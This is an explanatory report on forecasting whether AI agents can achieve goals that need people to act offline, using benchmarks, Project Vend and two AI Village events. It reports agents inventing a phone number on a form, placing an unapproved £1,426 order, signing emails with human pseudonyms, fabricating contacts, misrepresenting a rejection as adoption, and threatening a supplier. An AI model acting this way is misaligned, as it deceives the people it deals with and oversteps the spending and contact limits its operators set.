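# Forecasting whether AI agents can achieve goals that need people to act offline

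## What a goal that needs people offline consists of

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a browser, email or a payment card, and chooses its own next action. Agents now complete long computer tasks on their own, especially in software. Since 2025 several organisations have also given them goals that cannot be reached by computer work alone. Forecasting such an attempt means putting a probability on its success before the outcome is known, and it has to start from what the goal requires people to do. For example, if the goal is to hold a public event with 50 guests, an agent could draft the programme, build a sign-up page and write the invitations in a morning, but somebody would still have to unlock a room and 50 people would have to come on the right evening.

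An agent can write the software behind the sign-up page without needing anyone's agreement. It runs the code, reads the error message, changes a line and runs it again, at any hour and as often as needed. The event, by contrast, is an offline goal, meaning that an agent can reach it only if at least one person does something in the physical world. Each part that a person must carry out, such as attending, delivering, signing or cleaning, is an offline step. The event has dozens of these, since every guest's arrival counts as one. The usual measure of ability at digital work, a model's time horizon, doesn't cover offline steps. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the tests behind this measure involve no human interaction and no real-world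 consequences.

### How an agent works and what it forgets

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". In AI Village, a project run by the charity AI Digest, a group of agents each get a computer and share a chat and a goal. The model receives a prompt, a block of text that describes its situation, its tools, its notes and the latest events. It replies with one action, such as clicking at certain coordinates, typing text or sending a message. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and adds it to the next prompt, and the model picks another action.

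The model can work only with what fits into its prompt, which is limited by the size of its context window. Filling the window doesn't help much, because models recall details less accurately as the text gets longer, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot". So the agent keeps notes. In AI Village, the software encourages the agent after every 40 actions to write down whatever it wants to remember, and the agent then starts a new session with those notes in its prompt. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them and can lose information it needs. AI Village reports that an agent sometimes leaves out the fact that it has a Twitter account and then never tweets again.

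Plain forgetting shows up as repeated or missing work. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, describes an error that is harder to catch, in which a summary keeps a conclusion but loses the doubt attached to it. A later session then takes "I verified this" at face value. For example, a note that reads "venue confirmed" might be based on an email in which the manager thought the room was probably free. A coding agent can check its notes by running the program again, but an event organiser has to think of ringing the manager.

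### From plan to repair

To get 50 guests into a room, an agent has to plan, get the access and approvals it needs, find people, instruct them, get them to act at the right place and time, check the result, pay or thank them, and fix what went wrong. These eight stages overlap, and the agent may have to fix problems at any point.

Planning takes an agent almost no effort, so plans tend to grow too large. Kozobarich recounts that when the AI Village agents received a tool for requesting human help, they took five minutes to turn a scavenger hunt into a "Global Data Mosaic" with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a schedule across 24 time zones. The plan then failed because it was too big. Some plans also depend on resources the agent does not have. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that OpenAI's o3 regularly imagined having resources such as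 a phone or a budget, though agents from late 2025 did much better on long, open-ended goals. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest a rule that would curb both faults, which is to delegate a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely, and otherwise to split it further. Under this rule, an agent could ask someone to "put out 50 chairs by half past six and send a photo", but not to "make the room welcoming".

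A goal that needs people offline also includes gates, which are points the agent cannot pass without a human identity, body, phone, signature or legal standing. An event has many of them, including accounts on booking sites, a phone number for the caterer, a way to pay the deposit, the rental contract and perhaps a permit. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most carefully itemised record of gates, from a test in which an agent built a simple app and published it in Apple's App Store. People had to step in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. For instance, Apple blocks simulated clicks on its two-factor login and requires a person to approve the release. The fifth was needed because the agent had lost track of credentials that the researchers had given it. The phone number field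 on the review form was another gate. The agent filled it in without asking anyone, using an invented number from those reserved for fiction, and Apple still approved the app.

A bluff of that kind works as long as nobody calls, but not for a contract, which needs a party that a court can hold to its terms. A human helper signed the venue rental for the event that AI Village agents organised in San Francisco in June 2026, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), a summary written by an AI model.

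The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, pays its costs and can step in. An intervention is an act by the operator or another helper that the agent did not arrange and that moved the project forward. Interventions affect how much of a success can be credited to the agent. If the agent hires a courier who fetches the cake, the courier has carried out an offline step. If a member of the operator's staff notices that nobody has ordered a cake and orders one, that is an intervention. It is less clear how to classify help that the agent requests from its own operator. Kapoor and colleagues count it as an intervention, which seems right because the agent neither found these people nor gave them a reason to act. A helper whom the operator assigns at the outset is part of the set-up, and a fair record lists that person next to the interventions.

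An agent first depends on strangers when it has to find people. In October 2025 the AI Village agents emailed more than 50 charities and other non-governmental organisations about a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. AI Digest's summary, also machine-written, lists no responses, but Kozobarich knows of one, a polite and probably automated rejection from Heifer International. The agents recorded it as proof that their tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling other prospects that Heifer's teams had adopted it.

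People who agree to help need instructions, and a fluent agent can wrongly assume it has told them enough. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a wide gap in rank or experience leads to errors because the senior person assumes too much and says too little, and the junior person doesn't like to ask. A volunteer who hasn't seen the agent's notes, for example, won't know which of two doors on the street is the right one unless the agent tells her. She also has to arrive at seven on the agreed day with the key.

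Checking and paying often go together. RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents hire people, lets an agent post a job, accept an applicant, check the worker's evidence and then release the payment, which a third party holds in escrow. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats this as an early marketplace interface and found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and verifying human work across institutions, so the agent has to improvise most of the process. Repair means finding a replacement. The triggers that Tomašev and colleagues list for handing a task to someone else are that the other party stops responding, overspends or delivers something that fails the check. A replacement can be hard to find at short notice, such as when a caterer drops out the day before an event.

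### Who the people are

An agent may do well with one kind of person and badly with another, because the two want different things from it and can refuse different things.

| Person | What they can refuse | What the agent can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hired worker | The job, the price, or a task that looks unsafe or odd | Money, clear instructions, prompt payment |
| Volunteer | Anything, at any time, without a reason | An interesting experience, a good cause, thanks |
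| Guest | To come, even after signing up | A worthwhile evening, food, the novelty of an AI host |
| Supplier or official | To deal with software at all, or to waive a rule | Payment, complete paperwork, a person who will sign |
| Operator's staff | Approval for a purchase or a message, more time or money | Hardly anything; they want the project to run |

Curiosity has so far been an important motive for volunteers. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo writes that she offered to help the AI Village agents with their first event in 2025 mainly because it sounded interesting and she wanted to see what would happen. Agents can draw on this curiosity, but it will probably fade as such requests become common. The same caution applies to guests and buyers. AI Digest concedes that these were often viewers of the Village, who already liked the project.

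Guests can also refuse without saying so, by signing up and not coming. The June 2026 event had more than 70 sign-ups and 15 guests, so turnout was at most about a fifth of sign-ups. At that rate, getting 50 guests would take well over 200 sign-ups. One event cannot establish a general rate, but it is enough reason not to assume that everyone who signs up will come.

The operator's staff are the exception in the table because the agent does not have to persuade them to help. When staff carry the chairs for a project, a forecaster learns about the agent's planning but very little about whether strangers would have carried them.

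### What sets offline steps apart

Replies are slow. In the app experiment, the agent needed about 45 minutes to build and submit the app, and Apple took ten days to decide. The experiment cost roughly $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had answered. Part of this expense is avoidable, since the agent cut its hourly cost from $35 to $3 along the way without prompting. But the agent could not avoid the ten-day wait, and an event involves many such waits, some of which cannot start until others end.

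The date of an event doesn't move when the agent falls behind. If an agent planning a Saturday party doesn't find a venue until Sunday, it is too late to hold the party, whereas an agent that finishes its code on Sunday instead of Saturday is only a day late.

Errors also do more harm when a goal needs people offline. Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions by agents that its customers run, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. But almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where undoing things is routine. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and event organisers send similar emails all the time. Agents can spend money just as easily. One of the seven agents organising a meetup in Manchester in April 2026 placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and lost its email access as a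 result. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* reports this, citing another of the agents, which gave its records to a reporter who asked for them.

Agents also see the scene badly. They know a room from photographs, a webcam or what someone tells them. At the San Francisco event, three agents looked at a coat hanger on camera and gave three different wrong answers. An agent may therefore not notice that the projector is pointing at a wall.

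Finally, a goal that needs people offline depends on their consent. Unlike a program, a person may refuse, agree and not turn up, or want to know who is asking. Operators also restrict agents to protect the people agents contact. AI Village agents must get approval before contacting anyone who has not written to them first. AI Village introduced this rule because the agents often overestimated how much recipients would value their messages. If few guests come to an agent's event, the reason may therefore be the operator's caution as much as the agent's skill.

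### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlled undersea work to the levels for self-driving cars. For AI agents, it adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. (An "operator" here is a user who directs every move, not the organisation that runs the agent.) The 2025 paper argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A weak agent left running alone therefore has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before each step.

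Their scale looks at one user and one agent. An offline goal brings in other people, and what matters then is who found them and who told them what to do. A plainer ladder for that purpose has five rungs:

1. A person runs the project and uses AI for texts, lists and ideas.
2. A person and an agent plan together, and the person deals with everyone outside.
3. The agent makes the decisions, and a helper supplied by the operator carries out most offline steps.
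4. The agent finds and directs outsiders, while the operator clears gates and approves spending or messages.
5. The agent finds and directs everyone itself, and the operator only pays and watches.

The June 2026 event belongs mostly on rung 3, since the operator lent the agents an experienced organiser for a week with $1,000 to spend. The Manchester meetup's rung depends on whose account you use. The event's page, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), describes it as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell", an agent, which would put it on rung 5. But Semafor reports three humans overseeing the team, and somebody cut off an agent's email after the catering order. This human involvement puts the meetup on rung 4 at most, and the page's "entirely" deserves little weight without a list of what those three people did.

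An agent's level of autonomy can vary within a project. It may handle publicity alone and leave the contract to a person, so it is better to grade each stage separately. Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by having an agent attempt a task without help, then adding help each round until it succeeds. An event can't be repeated with the same guests under the same conditions, so the agent's level has to be judged from a record of who did what, kept as the work happens.

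## What digital tests measure and how far the results carry over

Few attempts at offline goals come with a good record of who did what, whereas digital tests of AI models produce thousands of scored runs. The best-known result from such tests is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures it mostly on software tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This does not show that an agent has an even chance of organising a small public event, even though a skilled person could probably do so in about 27 hours of work, because the tests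 differ from an event in ways that matter for a forecast.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, the shortest of which take a person a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?) and the longest many hours. Professionals in software, machine learning and security did most of the tasks against the clock. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

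p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into 50%. An agent therefore has a 50% chance at tasks as long as its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% only on tasks of roughly five to seven hours.

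The formula's only input about a task is how long a person needs to do it, so it doesn't account for the chance that someone else, such as a landlord, might say no.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the hours in a time horizon describe the difficulty of the task, though people often misread them as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The chance of success also differs between tasks at the horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing what kind of task an agent faces therefore helps a forecaster more than knowing the task's exact length.

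The human times also come from people new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real repairs to METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Experienced event organisers probably have a similar advantage over newcomers, because they already know, for example, which venue managers answer the phone.

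The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range of uncertainty for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which is why the longer tasks in the November update matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off.

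### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely described, and a program can usually score them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary work, by contrast, often involves other parties, limited resources, changing circumstances and a need for high reliability. In 2025 they tested whether such differences matter by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task was novel, used up a limited resource or had an environment that changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But models improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau on the messy half.

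The transcripts suggested two reasons messy tasks were harder. Agents had trouble judging their own answers when nothing told them whether they were right, for example when they had to guess a hidden mathematical function and could not test their guesses freely. They also failed to look for information. In one task, the instructions for a programming interface were in a file on the same computer, but the agents typically guessed at the commands first and opened the file only after an error. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may no longer make the same mistakes. The similar pace of improvement matters more today. It is somewhat encouraging for offline goals, but even the messier tasks were software and research tasks without offline steps.

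METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields of digital work, though from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that performance drops substantially when work is scored holistically instead of by an algorithm. The November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

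The same article gives a likely reason for the unevenness. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. It works well when a computer can check thousands of attempts quickly, and poorly when success is vague or slow to confirm. Organizing an event is especially poorly suited to this training because it yields one result after weeks of work, and even then it is hard to tell whether a low turnout was due to the invitation or the weather.

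Figures from inside AI companies show how far agents' results can fall on real work, even when that work is entirely digital. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

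Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to calculate that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that benchmark trends imply tasks 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that gap arises because the two sides time different people. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. He also argues that the gap is widening, which would be harder to explain away, but a few months of data from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

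### Tests with a simulated customer

Some benchmarks include another party in the task. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024. A second language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules and make the right changes through its tools. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, the test then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one, so an agent that handles the conversation well but books the wrong flight gets no credit.

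In the successor, τ²-bench, the customer has tools too. The telecoms tasks involve a fault that the agent can't repair alone, because only the customer can use some of the necessary tools. The agent must tell the customer what to do and learn from the customer what happened. This is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to an agent directing a volunteer. Models initially did clearly worse when they shared the tools with the customer than when they had them all. Recent scores show almost no sign of that difficulty. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%, with several other models close behind.

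This suggests that a capable agent can give usable step-by-step instructions to someone who wants to follow them. The simulated customer has a strong reason to cooperate because its phone service is broken. The simulation leaves out competing demands on the customer's time and any suspicion that the message is a scam. A volunteer at a park cleanup has a weaker motive to cooperate and can go home.

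Sierra's later tests show that a high score on one kind of conversation doesn't guarantee a high score on another. *𝜏³-Bench* added a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, and the best model when the test was released completed about 25% of the tasks. That model completed only 40% even when it was given exactly the documents it needed. Sierra later reported a best result of about 37% without that help. These scores are probably out of date because newer models have appeared, but any venue with a rulebook poses the same difficulty, because the agent has to work out which rule applies and then act on it in the right order.

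The voice tests are even closer to event work, since many caterers and caretakers prefer talking to writing. Sierra simulated callers who had accents, interrupted the agent and spoke over background noise. Under these conditions, voice agents completed 26 to 38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents that could reason before replying. The voice agents often misheard a name or email address early on and could not identify the customer, so the later steps failed too. An agent that books a hall by email might therefore do much better than the same agent on the phone.

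These benchmarks also measure consistency. The usual score is the average over single attempts, while a stricter one, written pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. On CAR-bench, which also reports both scores, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on single attempts and 0.58 on three out of three. If every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, the second score would be only 0.67³, or 0.30. The much higher actual score means that the agent reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. On tasks with an ambiguous request, Claude's score for three out of three was 0.46.

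The offline goal determines which of the two scores matters. An event takes place once, so the single-attempt score is the closer match. A shop has to open every day, and an agent with an independent 95% chance of getting through each day without a serious mistake would have only about a 21% chance of getting through 30 days in a row.

### A vending business, simulated and real

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, has tested the same kind of business both in simulation and in an office. Its benchmark, Vending-Bench, has a language model run a simulated vending machine over a long period. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic moved the idea into Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. (Andon Labs later put agents in charge of a full-size shop in the same city and a café in Stockholm.)

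The office shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, called Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, kept notes on its balance and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack. It could also request physical labour by email, and Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves. According to Anthropic, the email tool could not reach the outside world, and Claudius did not know that the wholesaler it emailed was Andon Labs. People assigned in advance by the operator thus did every offline step except buying, which puts the shop on rung 3 of the ladder of autonomy.

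Claudius still lost money. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, after an employee's joke request for a tungsten cube made them popular. When offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. Nearly all its buyers were Anthropic employees, who had a 25% discount, and when a customer pointed this out, it announced an end to the codes but brought them back within days.

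The agent quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, took up a suggestion to offer pre-orders and refused to order harmful goods. Most of its failures concerned money, memory and saying no, all of which an agent handles digitally. These failures appeared in the office because the customers there had wishes of their own. Some immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, which a simulated buyer does only if somebody has programmed it to.

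One failure did involve the physical work. At the end of March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs. When a real employee said no such person existed, it threatened to look for other restocking services. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Andon Labs had strong reasons to keep helping anyway, but an ordinary supplier might well have stopped serving it.

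Anthropic argued that better instructions, tools and models could fix many of these faults, and later events partly support this. Andon Labs gave Claudius more advanced tools after the first phase, which made it more reliable, and in a second phase with newer models the shop mostly stopped losing money. But when The Wall Street Journal hosted a version of Claudius in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters talked it into giving away much of its stock, including a PlayStation, and it lost hundreds of dollars. Project Vend therefore supports more optimism about an agent's bookkeeping than about its dealings with people who have the time and motive to exploit it. It provides very little evidence about recruiting, because the project supplied the helpers.

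### The case for open-world evaluations

Project Vend is an example of what Kapoor and colleagues call an open-world evaluation: a long, messy task in a real setting, which researchers judge by reading closely what the agent did. Their own App Store test is another. They propose five features for recognising one, though a project need not have all of them:

- The task takes place among live users, services or platforms.
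- It would take a person days or weeks and has many connected steps.
- There are few enough tasks for researchers to study each one in detail.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- The assessment relies mainly on the agent's logs, rather than on a single score.

They argue that ordinary benchmarks can err in both directions. If a task is specified precisely enough to score automatically, developers can also train for it, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. A capable agent may also fail a benchmark because of a CAPTCHA, a request limit or too small a budget. In a field test, someone can clear such obstacles and see what the agent does next. Field tests can also reveal behaviour that a final score hides. For example, the App Store agent's invented phone number was discovered only in the logs, and Apple approved the app even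 though its sound switch did nothing.

A survey of earlier field tests found that agents stayed on course over long coding projects but failed easily when they had to work from what they saw on a screen. Success often depended on human help. Almost every published test lacked at least one important piece of information, such as a list of interventions, public logs, a full account of costs or a clear statement of what the test was meant to measure. Often the only account of a test came from the people who ran it.

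Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of field tests. Other researchers can't repeat a test exactly, because the internet and the people involved change. With only one or two runs, luck can affect the result more than any difference between models. Judging the result takes expertise and a lot of time, and even a careful reader may miss something in logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Permitted help makes it harder to separate what the agent did from what people did for it.

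These tests look for the upper limit of what an agent can do under favourable conditions, as an early warning of abilities that may soon become common. This is their most serious weakness for forecasting, because a forecast usually concerns one ordinary attempt. If an agent would succeed at a task one time in ten and a team publishes the run that worked, that run proves the task is possible, but a reader who took it as typical would be far too confident. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting success per dollar or over many attempts where possible. Repeated attempts are cheap for a small app but awkward for an event with a hired room.

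Some of their other recommendations are easier to apply to offline goals. They ask researchers to record when, why and how anyone intervened, to do dry runs, and to have a second agent watch the first for anomalies. Such a monitor might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it. They plan to include physical tasks in later tests, which would help fill the largest gap in the evidence.

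### Whether better models will close the gap

The optimistic view is that offline goals are just another kind of messy task, which agents will manage somewhat later than clean ones. The pace of improvement on METR's messier tasks fits this view, as do the near-perfect scores on τ²-bench's telecoms tasks. If real work is harder by a fixed factor, exponential growth closes the gap quickly. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap would close in about a year. Kwa and colleagues likewise argued in 2025 that a constant error in the horizons matters much less for long-range forecasts than a change in the growth rate.

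The calculation works only if the gap is a matter of difficulty, which is plausible for parts of an offline goal. A better agent will make a more modest plan, remember which venue it has booked, write clearer instructions and notice sooner that the caterer hasn't replied. Claudius's improvement suggests that such gains carry over from digital tests to a real business.

Access limits are different, because a more capable agent still can't approve its own app release at Apple or sign a rental contract. A company, an official or a legislature may decide to remove these limits, but that decision doesn't depend on METR's curve. An operator can also remove some of them in an afternoon by assigning a person to sign.

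Other people's choices fall in between, because an agent's ability can influence them but not settle them. An agent that writes to 20 venues needs only one to say yes, so patience and good messages can make up for a high rate of refusal. They can't do so when the goal depends on one permit office or one famous speaker. People may even trust agents less as agents improve, because more agents will send polite, well-written requests to the same people, who may start to ignore them.

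A new model with a longer time horizon should therefore raise a forecast most when the agent has many possible helpers, enough time to replace those who refuse, and an operator who will clear barriers for it. It should raise the forecast much less when the goal needs a particular person's consent by a fixed date. None of these tests measured how often strangers agree to an agent's request, or how many of those who agree then turn up.

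## Two public events organised by agents, June 2025 and June 2026

A public event shows whether strangers say yes to an agent and whether they then turn up. Agents in the AI Village organised one in San Francisco in June 2025 and another there a year later. The first time, they wanted 100 guests and got 23, after a month of work, much of which produced no results. The second time, newer models had $1,000 and an experienced organiser to help them. They prepared the event in six days and it ran far more smoothly, and 15 people came. Because the two groups had very different help, we can't safely conclude from these events that agents have become better at logistics or worse at drawing a crowd.

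### How the Village runs

AI Digest has run the Village every weekday since April 2025. It began with four agents working two hours a day. By June 2026 it had more than 15 agents and normally ran four hours a day. Running it then cost around $10,000 a month, according to *How the AI Village works* by AI Digest's founder, Adam Binksmith. Kozobarich reports that it has since grown to 27 agents and eight hours a day. Each agent has a computer, a Google account with email, and an account on GitHub, a site for storing code and documents. The public can watch the agents live on a website.

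In *The AI Village*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Binksmith explained that agents could add a line to their notes after each chat message or computer session. By 2026 they could also query a record of the chat. But if one agent invents a fact in the chat, the others may still write it down and start their next sessions with it in their notes.

The rules for human participation changed more between the two events than the software did. From April to August 2025, any viewer could write in the group chat. Viewers got the agents unstuck, sent them on detours and occasionally trolled them. AI Digest then closed the chat to the public because newer models could manage without this help and the staff wanted to see what they did alone. According to Binksmith, staff now send one message at the start of a goal and perhaps one to four more during the week. The agents therefore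 had informal help from many viewers in June 2025 but not in June 2026.

### June 2025: a story in a park

In May 2025 AI Digest let the agents choose their next goal, and they chose to write an interactive story. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, the staff hinted that this was a modest aim for a team of leading models. The agents then combined their idea with a suggestion from Twitter, and their new goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

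Accounts differ on how long this took. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a summary written by a model, gives 33 days and 48 hours of running time, while Binksmith said in the interview that it took about 30 days and 60 hours. The 48-hour figure is more likely to be right, because there were 24 weekdays from 16 May to 18 June and the agents ran for two hours on each. Binksmith seems to have multiplied 30 days by two, which would include weekends.

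OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the whole story, called *Resonance*, in the chat within hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides. Another OpenAI model, o3, took charge of finding a venue and first made up a budget, which Binksmith remembers as $2,000. The agents ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets by wheelchair access and audio equipment. Over 26 days they sent only eight emails to venues: one from o3, three from Sonnet, and four from Claude Opus 4, which had joined about a week into the project. One venue replied with a price of $7,500. Among the free rooms, one in a city building with 280 seats required an application 30 days ahead, and one in an Oakland library closed at 5:30 pm on Saturdays, too early for the 7 pm start the agents wanted.

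The library didn't answer its email, so Opus concluded that somebody would have to call. None of the agents could make phone calls. Sonnet asked AI Digest's staff to do it, while o3 insisted that it could handle calls itself. Ten minutes after Sonnet's request, a viewer volunteered to call, then noticed that the library took bookings online. Another viewer suggested that venues were treating the emails as spam because an AI model had signed them, so the agents gave themselves human-sounding names. o3 became "Olivia Zhao". A pseudonym may get more replies, but it also hides from venue managers that the emails come from an AI.

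Binksmith finally told the agents to stop looking for venues, pick a public park without applying for a permit, and concentrate on getting people to come. AI Village dates this to day 20 of the project, but in the log on AI Digest's page it comes a few days later, eight days before the event. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park. This was the most important intervention of the project, because the agents no longer had to pay for a venue, sign a contract or get a permit. Without it, they might well have reached 18 June with no place to meet.

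#### The list that never existed

While Sonnet was setting up a sign-up form and advertising the event on Twitter, o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When o3 told Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which gave the other agents something to search for. All four then searched for the contacts for four days. At one point o3 reported digital fingerprints for nonexistent files. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox but found only the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

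The agents carried on even after several people told them that the list had never existed. Five days before the event, Binksmith wrote in the chat that one of the agents had probably made it up and all of them had then recorded it in their memories. AI Digest later put the loss at eight hours, a sixth of the project's running time. Kozobarich describes an incident in which agents looked for a document they had invented and treated the staff's correction as gaslighting. If several agents share a false note, an operator may therefore need to do more than tell them it is false.

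The agents didn't notice the real sign-ups for a while. They made several forms that outsiders couldn't open, and o3 kept posting broken links because it typed them from memory, until viewers taught it to paste them. An invitation on Partiful, an event website, failed because the site required phone verification by text message. Two days before the event, the agents believed that nobody had signed up, but Opus then opened the right form and found eight sign-ups.

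#### The host and the evening

AI Digest promised to send someone to livestream the event but left the agents to find a person to lead it. Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. Sonnet had also asked on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo answered on 17 June, the day before the event. Her account is the best first-hand source on the evening, and it shows that the agents could be both quick and unreliable when they had a willing helper.

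Sonnet replied to her within 15 minutes with the place, the time and a clear description of what she would do. When she didn't answer at once, the agents listed her in their notes as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and considered an urgent follow-up after 17 minutes. She then wrote three emails in just over an hour, asking for the step-by-step guide they had promised and offering to talk, but got no reply because the agents' working day had ended. They came back at 6 pm on the day of the event, and the slides reached her at 6:08, less than an hour before the start. The guide never came, and the QR code they sent her didn't work. She went to the park anyway, because she takes her promises seriously. She brought her own satellite internet, since the park has poor phone reception, and used her earphones as a microphone for the stream.

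The audience voted at each turning point in the story. The slide after the first vote made no sense, so Schiavo reported it in the chat and the agents corrected the slides while everyone waited. Afterwards they tried to order her a cheese pizza as a thank-you, going from one delivery site to the next without a credit card. Just then, a stranger from a nearby running group offered the audience some leftover cheese pizza. A guest who wrote in the chat as "imago" confirmed that the agents hadn't ordered it and that nobody had gone out for any. Someone who saw only photographs of the evening could easily have thought the agents had supplied it. The guest counted two pizzas, while Schiavo and AI Village both say there were three.

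AI Village and Binksmith both give the number of guests as 23. AI Digest's summary gives about 25, and Schiavo mentions "20-odd" in one place and "25 or so" in another. The only precise figure, 23, is consistent with the others, particularly if the higher estimates include the host and the person filming. Most of the guests were people Schiavo knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, or others interested in AI safety. One person told her they had flown in from Texas for the event. The agents persuaded one stranger to host, but it is unclear how many of the 23 guests came because of the agents' own publicity.

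### June 2026: a showcase in a hired venue

On 8 June 2026, AI Digest gave four newer agents, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, the goal "Organize an event!" The only requirements were that people could attend the event and that it took place at a venue in San Francisco. AI Digest asked for as many excited guests as possible but set no number. It also assigned Schiavo, the volunteer from 2025, to help the agents for a week. She would be on call from nine to five and could spend $1,000 on their behalf. She could object to their ideas or suggest alternatives, but her job was to support their aims over her own.

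Most of what follows comes from AI Digest's page on the event, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that quotes many of the original messages. The opening message and the quoted exchanges are first-hand, but the figures for sign-ups and guests come from the summary, so they are less reliable than the previous year's figure of 23.

The agents had agreed on an "AI Village Showcase" with games and demonstrations before Schiavo first greeted them. She offered them two venues, one for about 150 people and one for about 300, and they chose the smaller, The Fold. By the middle of the first afternoon, she had signed the contract, the venue was paid for, and an invitation page was online for Saturday 13 June. The only mistake was in the address, which said 29th Street instead of 26th, and Opus noticed it before it got onto the flyers.

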